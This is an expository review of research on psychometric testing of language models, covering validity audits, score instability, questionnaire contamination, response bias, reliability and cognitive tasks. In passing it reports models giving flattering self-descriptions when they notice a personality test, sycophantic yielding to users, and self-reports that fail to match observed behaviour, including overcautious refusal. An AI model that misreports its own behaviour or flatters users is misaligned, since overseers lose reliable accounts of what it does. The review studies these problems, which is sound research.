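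The audit was lenient about evidence, giving a study the top mark for any at all, but strict about transparency. Only two studies fully met the transparency requirement, though most of the others had made reasonable efforts and lost marks because they tested proprietary models that might later disappear. The four authors rated the studies through joint discussion, so there is no measure of how far independent raters would have agreed. The audit also can't show whether practice has improved since 2023.

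A larger review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covers benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that AI researchers use to compare models. It narrowed 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences, partly with a language model, to 445 that introduced a benchmark, which 29 experts then coded. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions covered contested concepts such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

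The 53.4% figure is probably too high, because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. It is also approximate, since two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers had an average agreement of .524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of these benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning and coding, so the review is only indirect evidence about personality questionnaires. Still, it suggests that psychologists won't learn to validate their tests better by borrowing AI researchers' methods for testing models.

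### How much the scores move

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of several of these choices. For their project, PERSIST, they gave more than two dozen models the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They put the questions in 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. In most experiments they set the temperature to 0, so very little of the variation in answers came from random sampling.

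Simply reordering the questions changed the answers. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 for individual questions on the five-point scale. A trait score should vary less because it averages several questions. With eight items that shifted independently, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.11. If a new order pushes related items in the same direction, the shifts won't cancel out as much.

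Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much less consistent and larger ones more consistent, though the comparison included only four larger models. Having models reason before answering generally made their answers vary more. Instructing a model to act as a teacher raised its scores on desirable traits, while an antisocial persona lowered them. Rewriting items to suit a language model (for example, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects") didn't make the answers more stable, so the oddness of asking a model about human feelings can't fully explain the instability.

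Tosato and colleagues also had to choose a rule for refusals. They discarded a whole run if one answer was invalid. This keeps invalid answers out of the data, but it means that a model prone to refusing is measured only on the runs in which it answered everything.

### Questionnaires the models already know

People rarely know how a psychologist will score their answers, but language models often have this information because questionnaires and their scoring rules are widely available online. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires covering personality, values, moral views and dark traits. The models matched items to the traits they measure almost perfectly, scoring .95 out of 1. When asked to aim for a particular score, GPT-5 missed it by an average of only 0.11 points per item. But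 the models were poor at reciting items word for word, partly because some paraphrased or refused, and they filled in a missing keyword correctly 41% of the time.

Han and colleagues treat all of this as contamination, meaning that the test material was in the training data, but some of the tasks provide weaker evidence for it than others. A model could infer that "is talkative" is about extraversion, and choose the answer that gives a high score, without having seen the questionnaire. Supplying the missing keyword is better evidence of memory, although some keywords are easy to guess. Newly written items would make a useful comparison, because a model that did equally well on them would be relying on general knowledge. Han and colleagues also didn't test whether familiarity with a questionnaire changes a model's scores when it isn't asked to aim for a particular score.

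Aadesh Salecha, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues came closer to testing this. In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Salecha and Eichstaedt describe giving models a 100-question Big Five survey in batches of different sizes, clearing the conversation between batches. In larger batches, the answers were more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic. The shift began after about five questions, or immediately if the researchers told the model at the start that it was taking a personality test.

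Salecha compares the effect to an average person suddenly scoring in the 90th percentile for extraversion, about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. People also give flattering answers, a form of response bias, but Eichstaedt says effects this large never occur in humans. Both researchers suspect the models learned the pattern from human text and from training on human feedback, though they haven't traced it to either.

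Paraphrasing the questions didn't reduce the shift, so exact memory of the items is unlikely to be the cause. This fits with Han and colleagues' finding that models identify what an item measures far more reliably than they recite it. Randomizing the order of the questions didn't reduce the shift either. That is compatible with the PERSIST results, because a new order can change individual answers without changing the average bias toward desirable ones. Reverse-coding the questions reduced the shift only a little.

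Using one conversation or many could change a model's score by more than a standard deviation, and neither method obviously gives the real score. A paper that doesn't report which one it used therefore omits an important detail.

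## Weak theory between test scores and traits

Even when a paper reports every choice behind a model's extraversion score, readers need a theory of extraversion to predict from that score how the model will behave. Many psychologists think their field's theories are too vague to support such predictions. In *Knowing What We're Talking About*, Peters and Crutzen (2024) describe a measurement crisis, which includes the jingle and jangle fallacies, and an underlying theory crisis. They cite Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019) and Eronen and Bringmann (2021) for both terms.

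The vagueness starts with definitions. Peters and Crutzen looked at five studies of "attitudes" in one health psychology journal and found that none defined the word. One study measured attitudes with statements such as "my health means everything to me", another by asking whether smoking was wise, and a third by asking whether public health rules were oppressive. A theory about attitudes could make different predictions for each of these measures.

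### Theories that risk little

Paul Meehl, Cronbach's co-author, argued that a vague theory can easily pass a test even if it is false. Suppose a theory predicts only that two attributes are positively related. Most psychological attributes correlate at least slightly with one another, so a large enough study will nearly always find some relation. That relation will be positive, as predicted, about half the time even if the theory is worthless. A prediction of a correlation between .28 and .32 would be easier to refute, because most possible results would contradict it, but few psychological theories are that precise.

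A failed prediction is also weak evidence against a vague theory. Suppose the theory is that agreeable people care about getting along with others. A researcher predicts from it that people who score high on agreeableness will more often go along with a stranger's wrong answer, runs the study and finds no relation. The researcher can reasonably reply that agreeable people disagree politely, that they care less about getting along with strangers, or that the questionnaire measured warmth and not compliance. The theory doesn't specify when caring about getting along leads people to give in, so the prediction was the researcher's guess about what the theory implied. For the same reason, a positive result would have given the theory little support.

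### The argument against trait scores for models

Language models make this problem worse, because the borrowed theory is about people. The argument against giving models trait scores has three premises:

1. A trait score is informative only if a theory says what else to expect from a respondent with that score.
2. The theory behind human trait scores leans on how people develop, on their biology and on the stability of their traits over time.
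3. Language models don't have these.

It follows that human trait theory doesn't tell us what to expect from a model with a given score.

The claim that models lack all three is clearly right about biology but more debatable about the others. *The Personality Illusion* treats training as a rough counterpart of human development and reports that models' Big Five answers varied 40% less after post-training. A model's parameters also stay the same between conversations, a kind of stability that people don't have. But the study describes models as lacking intrinsic goals, motivations and consistent internal states. Even a good counterpart to development would help only if someone showed that it helps explain behaviour in the same way.

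The premise that a score needs a theory is easier to attack. Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary test X predicted sweaty palms whatever it measured. A researcher can likewise define a trait by what its score predicts, and call a model agreeable if models with that score tend to give in to users. The model doesn't have to have a childhood or a nervous system to fit this definition, but the researcher can't assume that any findings from the human literature apply to it. If a score predicts nothing outside the questionnaire, then on this definition it doesn't measure a trait.

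### Whether self-reports predict behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* ran this test on 12 post-trained models. The models filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from human psychology. In a card game that measures risk-taking, for example, each model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some would lose it points. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had each model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion.

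About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. One large model, Qwen3 235B, had 82% of its links in the expected direction. Persona prompts changed models' self-reports much more than their behavior. Telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy.

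These results are poor, but the test was hard. The study looked for links within each model, across different prompts, temperatures and repeated runs, and self-reports that hardly vary can't track much variation in behaviour. Broad traits also predict specific acts weakly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed about .20, according to Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*.

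That study, published in June 2026 by an overlapping team, gave self-report a better chance of predicting behaviour by using questionnaires based on the theory of planned behaviour alongside the Big Five. These questionnaires cover a person's attitudes and intentions toward one specific act. An item might read "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, such intentions correlate at about .47 with later behaviour.

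Kocielnik and colleagues had 11 models answer the questionnaire and do the task in the same conversation. The specific questions correlated .40 on average with behaviour across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, while the best Big Five trait for each task reached only .06 or .07. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation fell from .67 to .53 for honesty and from .47 to −.07 for sycophancy. Only two models still showed a clearly positive correlation overall.

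The sycophancy result suggests that much of the agreement came from having the questionnaire in view, which apparently changed how sycophantic the models were. Their self-reports were fairly similar in the two setups (a correlation of .59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−.02). The result from separate conversations is therefore the relevant one for anyone who wants to test a model once and predict what it will do for later users. Persona prompts made self-reports more consistent between conversations in most cases, but they didn't restore the link to behaviour in any model that had lost it.

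The theory behind the fourth task, on implicit bias, is hard to refute. The more strongly models said they intended to avoid bias, the more biased their answers were (a correlation of −.59). Kocielnik and colleagues count this as consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But they also cite weak positive correlations, of about .15 to .25, between people's stated and implicit attitudes, so a positive result might have looked just as consistent. Including this task lowers the average correlation within one conversation from .40 to .25.

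Card games and staged dilemmas differ greatly from ordinary use of language models. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) compared questionnaires with replies to real requests for advice or conversation. The study took 520 pairs of requests and ready-made replies and calculated the probability that each of eight models assigned to each reply, rather than letting the models write freely. A reply counted toward a trait or value if people's ratings of how well it matched their own thinking correlated with their scores on that trait or value.

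Two questionnaires on the same subject ranked a model's traits or values similarly, with average correlations of .74 for values and .77 for the Big Five. Questionnaires and reply probabilities agreed much less, with correlations between .11 and .31. Song and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires agree because their items reveal what they measure, which fits Han and colleagues' contamination study. Models asked which construct an item measured scored .68 to .84 out of 1 on average for the questionnaires and .10 for the realistic replies.

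This plausibly explains the agreement between questionnaires, but it is less clear that the replies are a better measure. Replies tagged with the same trait were no more alike in probability than replies grouped at random, so their average may be a poor measure of that trait in a model. A poor measure will correlate weakly even with a good questionnaire. The tags also came from people, so the method relies on human constructs too.

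### A questionnaire written for models

All of these studies used traits, values or theories that psychologists developed for people, so their results have two possible explanations. Models' self-reports may be a poor guide to their behaviour, or human traits may be the wrong terms for describing how models differ. In the second case, a model might still report its habits accurately if asked about habits it has.

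Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, set out to separate these explanations. Contreras wrote 240 statements and 60 short scenarios about things AI assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests, hedging and agreeing too readily. One statement is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each of the 300 items 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

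Factor analysis produced five factors, which together use 100 of the 240 statements. The factors are excellent by the usual internal checks. Those from the first 15 runs were almost identical to those from the last 15 (at least .957, where 1 is a perfect match), and the statements within each factor were highly consistent with one another (.930 or higher). But none of the factors correlated reliably with a Big Five trait.

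To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests. One asks for restaurant recommendations, which lets a model be opinionated without requiring it. Each of the 25 models answered each request five times, producing 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the same five factors, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table shows the correlations across the models.

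| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
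| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Human and model judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched the human ratings. The mean correlation between the two was .09 (95% CI −.07 to .18). Noise in the human ratings can't explain a correlation this low, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of at least .55. When Contreras corrected for unreliability in both measures, the correlations for four of the five factors stayed between −.18 and .26.

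The failure on guardedness is the most informative because people rated that factor most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports placed it slightly below the average model in guardedness, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 rises to .71 after the correction, but with only 25 models the interval around .40 runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). The self-reports may reflect how much unrequested material readers notice more than they reflect length. Verbosity is also the least secure of the five factors, because it changed considerably when Contreras left out OpenAI's four models.

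Contreras changed what the questionnaire asked about but kept its form, so the models rated statements on the same five-point scale as the Big Five Inventory. If the gap came mainly from borrowing human traits, questions about models' own habits should have largely closed it. They didn't, so the problem seems to lie mostly in self-report. Contreras suggests that post-training teaches a model to describe itself as a good assistant without making its behaviour match.

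The new constructs may not be the right ones. The items describe behaviour, but the five factors come from how models answered the items, and their behaviour may group into different factors. The rating format could also be a problem. When Contreras measured the same habits with the scenarios, in which models chose among four responses, the models ranked in an unrelated order (an average correlation of −.07 with the statements). Also, 20 requests cover only a small part of what assistants do.

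For responsiveness, self-report correlated .53 with the ratings of language-model judges but only .18 with those of people who rated the same kind of behaviour. Validating one automated measure with another can therefore mislead, since a researcher who used only language models as judges would have concluded that the scale worked. The evidence for this difference is a single test (p = .04) that Contreras didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so it needs repeating.

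### What wording can predict

Models' questionnaire answers can look much more impressive when researchers compare them with other questionnaire answers. One possible explanation comes from *Predicting Survey Responses* (2014), in which Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues argue that many survey findings are correlations that follow from the meanings of the questions. For example, someone who agrees that today is Monday will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, which psychologists would not consider a discovery. A less obvious case is that someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job".

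Arnulf and colleagues used text-analysis programs to measure how similar in meaning the items were in surveys of leadership, motivation and work outcomes. The similarity scores, computed without using anyone's answers, explained 60–86% of the variation in how strongly responses to different items correlated. The exception was a personality test, which the researchers had expected their theory to fit less well because its designers had avoided near-synonyms. Personality tests are only a partial exception, since Wulff and Mata's newer embeddings predicted correlations between personality scales moderately well.

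In *Measuring the menu, not the food*, Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon (2024) conclude that what psychologists take for a nomological network is often a semantic network, a map of how ideas are related in language. If they are right, correlations between questionnaires are much weaker evidence for a theory than Cronbach and Meehl hoped, because the meanings of the questions largely determine those correlations in advance.

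Their own example shows the limits of this conclusion. A text program rates "the lawn is wet" as closer to "it is raining" (.80) than to "the sun is shining" (.44). But rain makes lawns wet, and people write about the two together partly for that reason. A correlation that can be predicted from language may therefore also exist in the world. The questionnaire data add little evidence that it does, so researchers need another kind of observation, such as checking whether lawns are wet when it rains.

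The semantic account helps in judging a result from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*. They gave language models the answers of 816 people to a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and had the models answer nine other questionnaires as each person would. They compared the correlations between scales in the models' answers with those in the people's real answers. The two patterns matched closely, with the human correlations accounting for more than 88% of the variation in the models' correlations (R² > .88).

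Liu and colleagues see this as evidence of genuine psychological reasoning. The result is less surprising on the semantic account, because a model trained on vast amounts of text has learned that people who call themselves worriers also tend to call themselves stressed, and it can fill in a stress questionnaire accordingly. Similar wording alone doesn't explain the result, since the models did substantially better than a program that scored the similarity of the items. But a model can learn how descriptions of people usually fit together without learning what causes the traits. The result also isn't evidence about the model's own traits, because a model can accurately imitate an anxious person without being anxious.

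The models also exaggerated the correlations. For Gemini 2.5 the slope was 1.42, so a correlation of .30 in people became roughly .43 in the model's answers. Liu and colleagues explain that people misread items and lose concentration, which adds noise and weakens the correlations between their scores, while a model answers more consistently. This roughly accounts for the size of the difference. The human scales had an average reliability of .75, and correcting a correlation between two such scales means dividing it by .75, which gives a slope of 1.33.

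Their other evidence for this explanation is weaker. Adding random noise to a model's answers reduced the exaggeration, but noise would weaken the correlations regardless of what made them strong. When they kept only the people who answered more slowly, and presumably more carefully, the human correlations grew by about 8%, far short of 42%.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, found that larger models overstated human correlations by more than noise explains, while the smallest models understated them. They gave 14 models each student's answers to one questionnaire at a time, using seven questionnaires that 272 Taiwanese students had filled in. After correction for unreliability in the human scores, the slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters were still 1.19 to 1.39, whereas Liu and colleagues' corrected slopes were close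 to 1. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues always started from the Big Five, while Hsu and colleagues started from each questionnaire in turn.

A semantic explanation for the remaining exaggeration is that models answer as a typical person of the described kind would. Real people are often exceptions, such as the worrier who copes well in a crisis, and exceptions weaken correlations. Song and colleagues found a similar exaggeration when they told models to answer as an old person or a left-wing person. The models' value scores moved about three times as far as those of the corresponding groups of real people, relative to the spread of scores. This fits an explanation based on stereotypes better than one based on removing noise.

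Hsu and colleagues also have evidence against a simple semantic account. They identified a pattern of internal activity for each trait and checked whether traits that correlate in people had similar patterns in the model. The match was fairly strong (.66) in the largest post-trained model. Controlling for similarity in item wording changed the match by less than .03 in every model.

Defenders of the semantic account could answer that "meaning" includes everything a model has learned about how people describe one another. That may be true, but the account would then fit almost any result and be as hard to refute as the theories Meehl criticized. A test that the account could fail would use traits whose correlation in people is the opposite of what their descriptions suggest, with data collected after the model's training ended. The account would pass if models got those correlations wrong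 in the direction the descriptions suggest.

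## Reliability and how it misleads

Answers to the different statements in Contreras's questionnaire were highly consistent with one another, and repeated runs gave almost the same scores, yet the scores were only weakly related to people's ratings of the models' behaviour. This can happen because reliability depends only on whether differences between scores repeat, whatever causes them.

Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, treats every observed score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from true scores:

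reliability = σ²(true) / (σ²(true) + σ²(error))

Here σ is a standard deviation, a measure of spread, and σ² is the variance. A person's true score is the average they would get if they could take the test repeatedly without earlier attempts affecting later ones. The word "true" is misleading because this average includes any consistent bias in how they answer. If someone habitually ticks "agree", that habit becomes part of their true score.

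Researchers can estimate reliability by giving the test twice, or by giving two differently worded versions of it. The most common estimate, Cronbach's alpha, needs only one sitting. It is high when people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others. For k items whose average correlation with one another is r̄, the standardized formula is:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Twelve items with an average correlation of .38 give an alpha of .88, the figure Soto and John reported for their scales. Three such items would give .65, and 48 would give .97, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items are only loosely related. Alpha also doesn't show why the items correlate.

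### Separating trait from response bias

Language models sometimes agree with opposite statements, such as "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert" (Sühr and colleagues, cited in Lin). If one model tends to agree with everything and another tends to disagree with everything, any two items worded in the same direction will correlate across models, and alpha will be high.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the variation between models comes from this kind of response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of a scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. They describe the answer x that respondent i gives to item j as:

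xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

The midpoint of the scale is m, the respondent's trait level is θ, their response bias is b, and ε is random noise. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reverse-keyed item such as "I keep my cool". Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves:

- average answer to forward-keyed items: F = θ + b
- average answer to reverse-keyed items: R = 2m − θ + b

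The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. Half their difference therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

- trait estimate = m + (F − R)/2
- bias estimate = (F + R)/2 − m

The table applies these formulas to three invented respondents on a scale from 1 to 5, where m is 3. Each of the last two columns shows the scores they would get from a questionnaire with only one kind of item, after the usual recoding of reverse-keyed answers (6 minus the answer).

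| Respondent | F | R | Trait estimate | Bias estimate | Forward items only | Reverse items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Anxious person who tends to agree | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Model that agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The model's trait estimate is exactly at the midpoint, but a researcher would call the model anxious after using only forward-keyed items and calm after using only reverse-keyed items.

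### What separated the 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 post-trained models, 46 with public parameters and 10 proprietary. They presented each item in a new conversation at temperature 0 and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

They first checked how F and R correlate across respondents. The correlation will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F will have a low R, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, it was −.82 in people and +.68 in models. The correlations for the other four traits were also negative in people and positive in models.

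If ρ is this correlation, the bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents, ignoring noise. For neuroticism, that is 9% in people and 84% in models. Across the five traits, it is 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but leaving them out only lowered the models' correlations from .61–.81 to .55–.74.

These are shares, so they depend on how much models differ in the trait as well as on how biased they are. Because the models' trait estimates are close together, a moderate bias is enough to account for the larger share. The sizes of the biases are more informative about any one model. Averaged over the 14 instruments with both kinds of item, the absolute bias was .48 for open models, .23 for proprietary ones and .09 for the average human profile.

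The comparison with the average person makes models look more biased, because averaging over thousands of people cancels out their opposing tendencies to agree or disagree. Meyer and colleagues defend it because it also removes random noise from the human answers. They also report a comparison with individuals, in which the proprietary models were about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, about twice as biased on openness and extraversion, and in between on neuroticism.

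Among the open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were slightly less biased, but the correlations (−.14 to −.25) weren't statistically significant for any trait. Still, the 81–90% figure describes mostly small open models, half of them with 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. Ten proprietary models, tested in April and May 2026, were less biased, but there were too few for a separate estimate. The study gives a strong reason to check a leading model for response bias, but it doesn't show that bias makes up most of such a model's score.

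### Why alpha depended on the wording of the items

The same equations predict when alpha will be misleading. After recoding, an answer to a reverse-keyed item contains θ − b instead of θ + b. Bias therefore raises the covariance between two forward-keyed items to σ²(θ) + σ²(b) and lowers the covariance between a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item to σ²(θ) − σ²(b).

A scale with five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items has 45 pairs of items. If the models answering it differ only in bias, the 20 pairs with the same keying correlate positively and the 25 pairs with opposite keying correlate negatively. The average correlation is slightly below zero, which makes alpha negative. If all ten items were forward-keyed, every pair would correlate positively and alpha could be above .90, even though the models would be the same and would still not differ in the trait.

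Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of willingness to take risks. The larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models' answers were (a correlation of −.95). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was .61 and alpha ranged from .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −.52. The relation was much weaker in people (−.41), and their answers to balanced instruments stayed consistent.

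Many reverse-keyed items contain negations such as "not", which models may misread, but leaving those items out changed the correlations between F and R by no more than .08. The relation between keying and consistency also held in all ten ways of questioning the models, including with the answer scale flipped (−.83 to −.95), and was about as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. The −.95 would be weaker evidence on its own, because the balanced instruments also differ from the others in content. Together with the direct comparison of F and R, it is hard to explain without response bias.

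Some of the 24 risk measures were choices between gambles, which many researchers trust more than self-report. These tasks have the same problem. If the riskier gamble is always option B, a model that tends to answer B will appear risk-seeking. Bias was larger on the risk instruments (.51 on average) than on the personality scales (.30).

The cause is unknown. Training models to please users should make them agree too much, but some models leaned toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing. Meyer and colleagues also rule out socially desirable answering, because it would raise agreeableness and lower neuroticism and so would appear in the trait estimate. A balanced questionnaire therefore removes the bias toward agreeing from the score, but not flattering self-descriptions like those Salecha and Eichstaedt found.

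Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that they treated each model as one respondent in its default state, without personas, tested no models that had only been pretrained, and covered only personality and risk. Their equation also leaves out other response biases, such as favoring extreme answers or the midpoint. They suggest that flipping the answer scale for half the items, instead of rewording them, might separate bias from trait with less effort, but nobody has tested this.

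Contreras reverse-keyed about half of the original statements. In the final questionnaire, answers to the two kinds of item differed by at most 0.22 within a factor, which suggests little bias. But the boldness and verbosity scales kept few reverse-keyed items, so a high alpha on those two could come from either a trait or a habit of agreeing.

### The reliability paradox

Balanced items can't help if the respondents hardly differ. Laboratory tasks often have this problem, as *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) showed with some of the best-established effects in psychology.

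In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word appears in. They are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue letters. One large replication project found this effect in every attempt. Experimenters call an effect reliable when it nearly always appears. Researchers who study differences between people instead need a task to rank people in the same order each time.

When people differ little from one another, an average effect is easier to detect, but reliability is lower. Researchers test whether an average effect is real by dividing it by its standard error, which is smaller when people are alike. The spread between people is also the true variance in the formula for reliability, so a smaller spread lowers reliability.

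Suppose that conflict between word and colour slows people by 60 milliseconds (ms) on average. The standard deviation is 15 ms for people's true slowdowns and 20 ms for measurement error, so reliability is 15² / (15² + 20²) = 225/625 = .36. With 50 people, the standard error of the average is about 3.5 ms. The effect is about 17 times that, so it is easy to detect. Yet if one person's true slowdown is 15 ms larger than another's, a single session will rank the two in the wrong order about 30% of the time.

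Hedge and colleagues had students do seven such tasks twice, three weeks apart. Two studies of roughly 50 people each used the first four tasks in the table, and a third study of 40 people used the others.

| Task | Measure | Retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Slowing when word and colour conflict | .60 and .66 |
| Flanker | Slowing when surrounding arrows point the wrong way | .40 and .57 |
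| Go/no-go | Responses to a letter that people should ignore | .76 and .76 |
| Stop-signal | Estimated time needed to cancel a response | .36 and .49 |
| Posner cueing | Benefit of a correct hint about location | .70 |
| Number and side | Faster left-hand responses to small numbers | .22 |
| Navon | Faster recognition of a large letter than of the small letters it consists of | 0 |

The Navon effect is the clearest case. On average, it was about the same size in both sessions, but a student's result in one session did not predict that student's rank in the other. The same students' scores on an impulsivity questionnaire designed to tell people apart had reliabilities of .70 to .91.

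Reliability was low mainly because the students' slowdowns differed little, not because measurement errors were large. On the flanker task the error was only 15 ms, but a reliability of .40 implies that the students' true slowdowns had a spread of only about 12 ms. Calculating the slowdown by subtraction contributes to this. In the first study, reaction times had a reliability of .74 with matching arrows and .66 with conflicting arrows, but the difference between them had a reliability of .40. People who are fast in one condition are usually fast in the other, so subtracting removes most of the differences between people while keeping the error from both measurements.

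Low reliability also makes relations between tasks harder to detect, because measurement error weakens correlations. If two abilities truly correlate at .50 and each test has a reliability of .60, a study needs 84 people instead of 29 to have a good chance of detecting the relation. Hedge and colleagues thought that such tasks could still be useful for comparing groups, but *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that error weakens these comparisons too. In the example above, error increases the standard deviation within each group from 15 ms to 25 ms, so two groups whose averages differ by 15 ms are one standard deviation apart in true scores but only 0.6 apart in measured scores.

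Better tasks can partly solve the problem. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* changed the flanker task, and a combination of the Stroop task with a similar one, so that people had to process the conflicting information. The new versions reliably measured differences between people in under 100 trials per task. More trials also help. In the worked example, quadrupling the number of trials halves the error to 10 ms and raises reliability from .36 to .69.

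### Ranking models on cognitive tasks

An effect that appears in every language model may likewise be useless for ranking them. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open models a flanker task in text. The model sees a string such as "BBCBB" and has to give the response assigned to the middle letter. Two letters are assigned to one response and two to another. All six models were nearly perfect when the surrounding letters called for the same response as the middle one. When the surrounding letters called for the other response, accuracy fell to about 40–60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

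The drop is a solid finding about these models as a group, but it is weak evidence of which one controls its attention best. De Langis and colleagues used 30 versions of each prompt and found that changing the version could reverse which of two models scored higher. Across their five tasks, when Qwen2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B led the other by at least ten percentage points with one version, there was a 16% chance that it trailed by at least ten with another.

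Researchers can run far more trials on a model than on a person, which reduces some errors but not others. Suppose the true drop in accuracy on the flanker task's conflict trials varies across models with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With 100 conflict trials per model and accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is 5 points, so reliability is 4/(4 + 25) = .14. With 10,000 trials, the sampling error falls to 0.5 points and reliability rises to .94. If the true drop were the same for every model, reliability would be zero regardless of the number of trials.

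Suppose also that each model's drop shifts by about 5 points from one prompt wording to another, in different directions for different models. A researcher who runs 10,000 trials twice with the same wording will find a retest reliability of .99. A colleague who repeats the study with a new wording will find a correlation of only about .14 between the two sets of scores. Spreading the trials over 30 wordings would also shrink the error from wording and raise reliability to about .79.

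Setting the temperature to 0 can make the problem harder to notice, because the model gives nearly the same answer each time. A second run is then much like marking the same answer sheet twice. Lin still advises researchers to repeat the test, because rounding differences in the computation and unannounced updates can change the answers. But high agreement between runs mostly shows that the software is stable.

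Models sometimes differ from one another more than people do. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 cognitive tasks. On the Stroop task, the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56% when word and colour conflicted, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. Models gave the word instead of the colour on 38% of conflict trials, compared with 4% for people, and every family of models made this error more often than people did. But for the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more, the drop in accuracy was about 4 points larger than in people, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A task that small models fail and large models pass can rank models consistently.

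Such a ranking may mostly reflect general ability. On 12 of the 13 tasks, overall scores had reliabilities between .87 and .999. The main dimension underlying the scores correlated .80 with the logarithm of model size. Grouping the tasks under headings such as working memory and cognitive control didn't reliably improve predictions for new families of models, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. The scores are therefore very repeatable, but there is little evidence that they measure the separate abilities in the headings. Hou and colleagues used overall performance partly because of Hedge and colleagues' findings on differences between conditions. The Stroop effect is such a difference, so the high reliabilities don't apply to it.

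The exception was a wagering task, with a reliability of .52. Models judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar, then bet one or two sweets on each answer. People's bets indicate how confident they are. But 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet, including one that got 87% of its answers right and always bet low. When Hou and colleagues relabelled the bets A and B, and swapped the labels between runs, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. Only seven chose mostly by the amount. For most models, the task measured a preference for a label, the same kind of bias that Meyer and colleagues found in choices between gambles.

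### How stable models' answers are

Single answers are fairly noisy. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), models saw three questionnaire items twice with identical prompts and gave the same answer in 70.5% of cases, with a correlation of .55. Averages over 35 items that appeared in more than one questionnaire were much steadier, correlating .915 across 50 models. Averaging reduces error, as the formula for alpha implies. But an average over items from many questionnaires may partly reflect how high a model tends to answer in general, so its stability isn't evidence of a stable trait.

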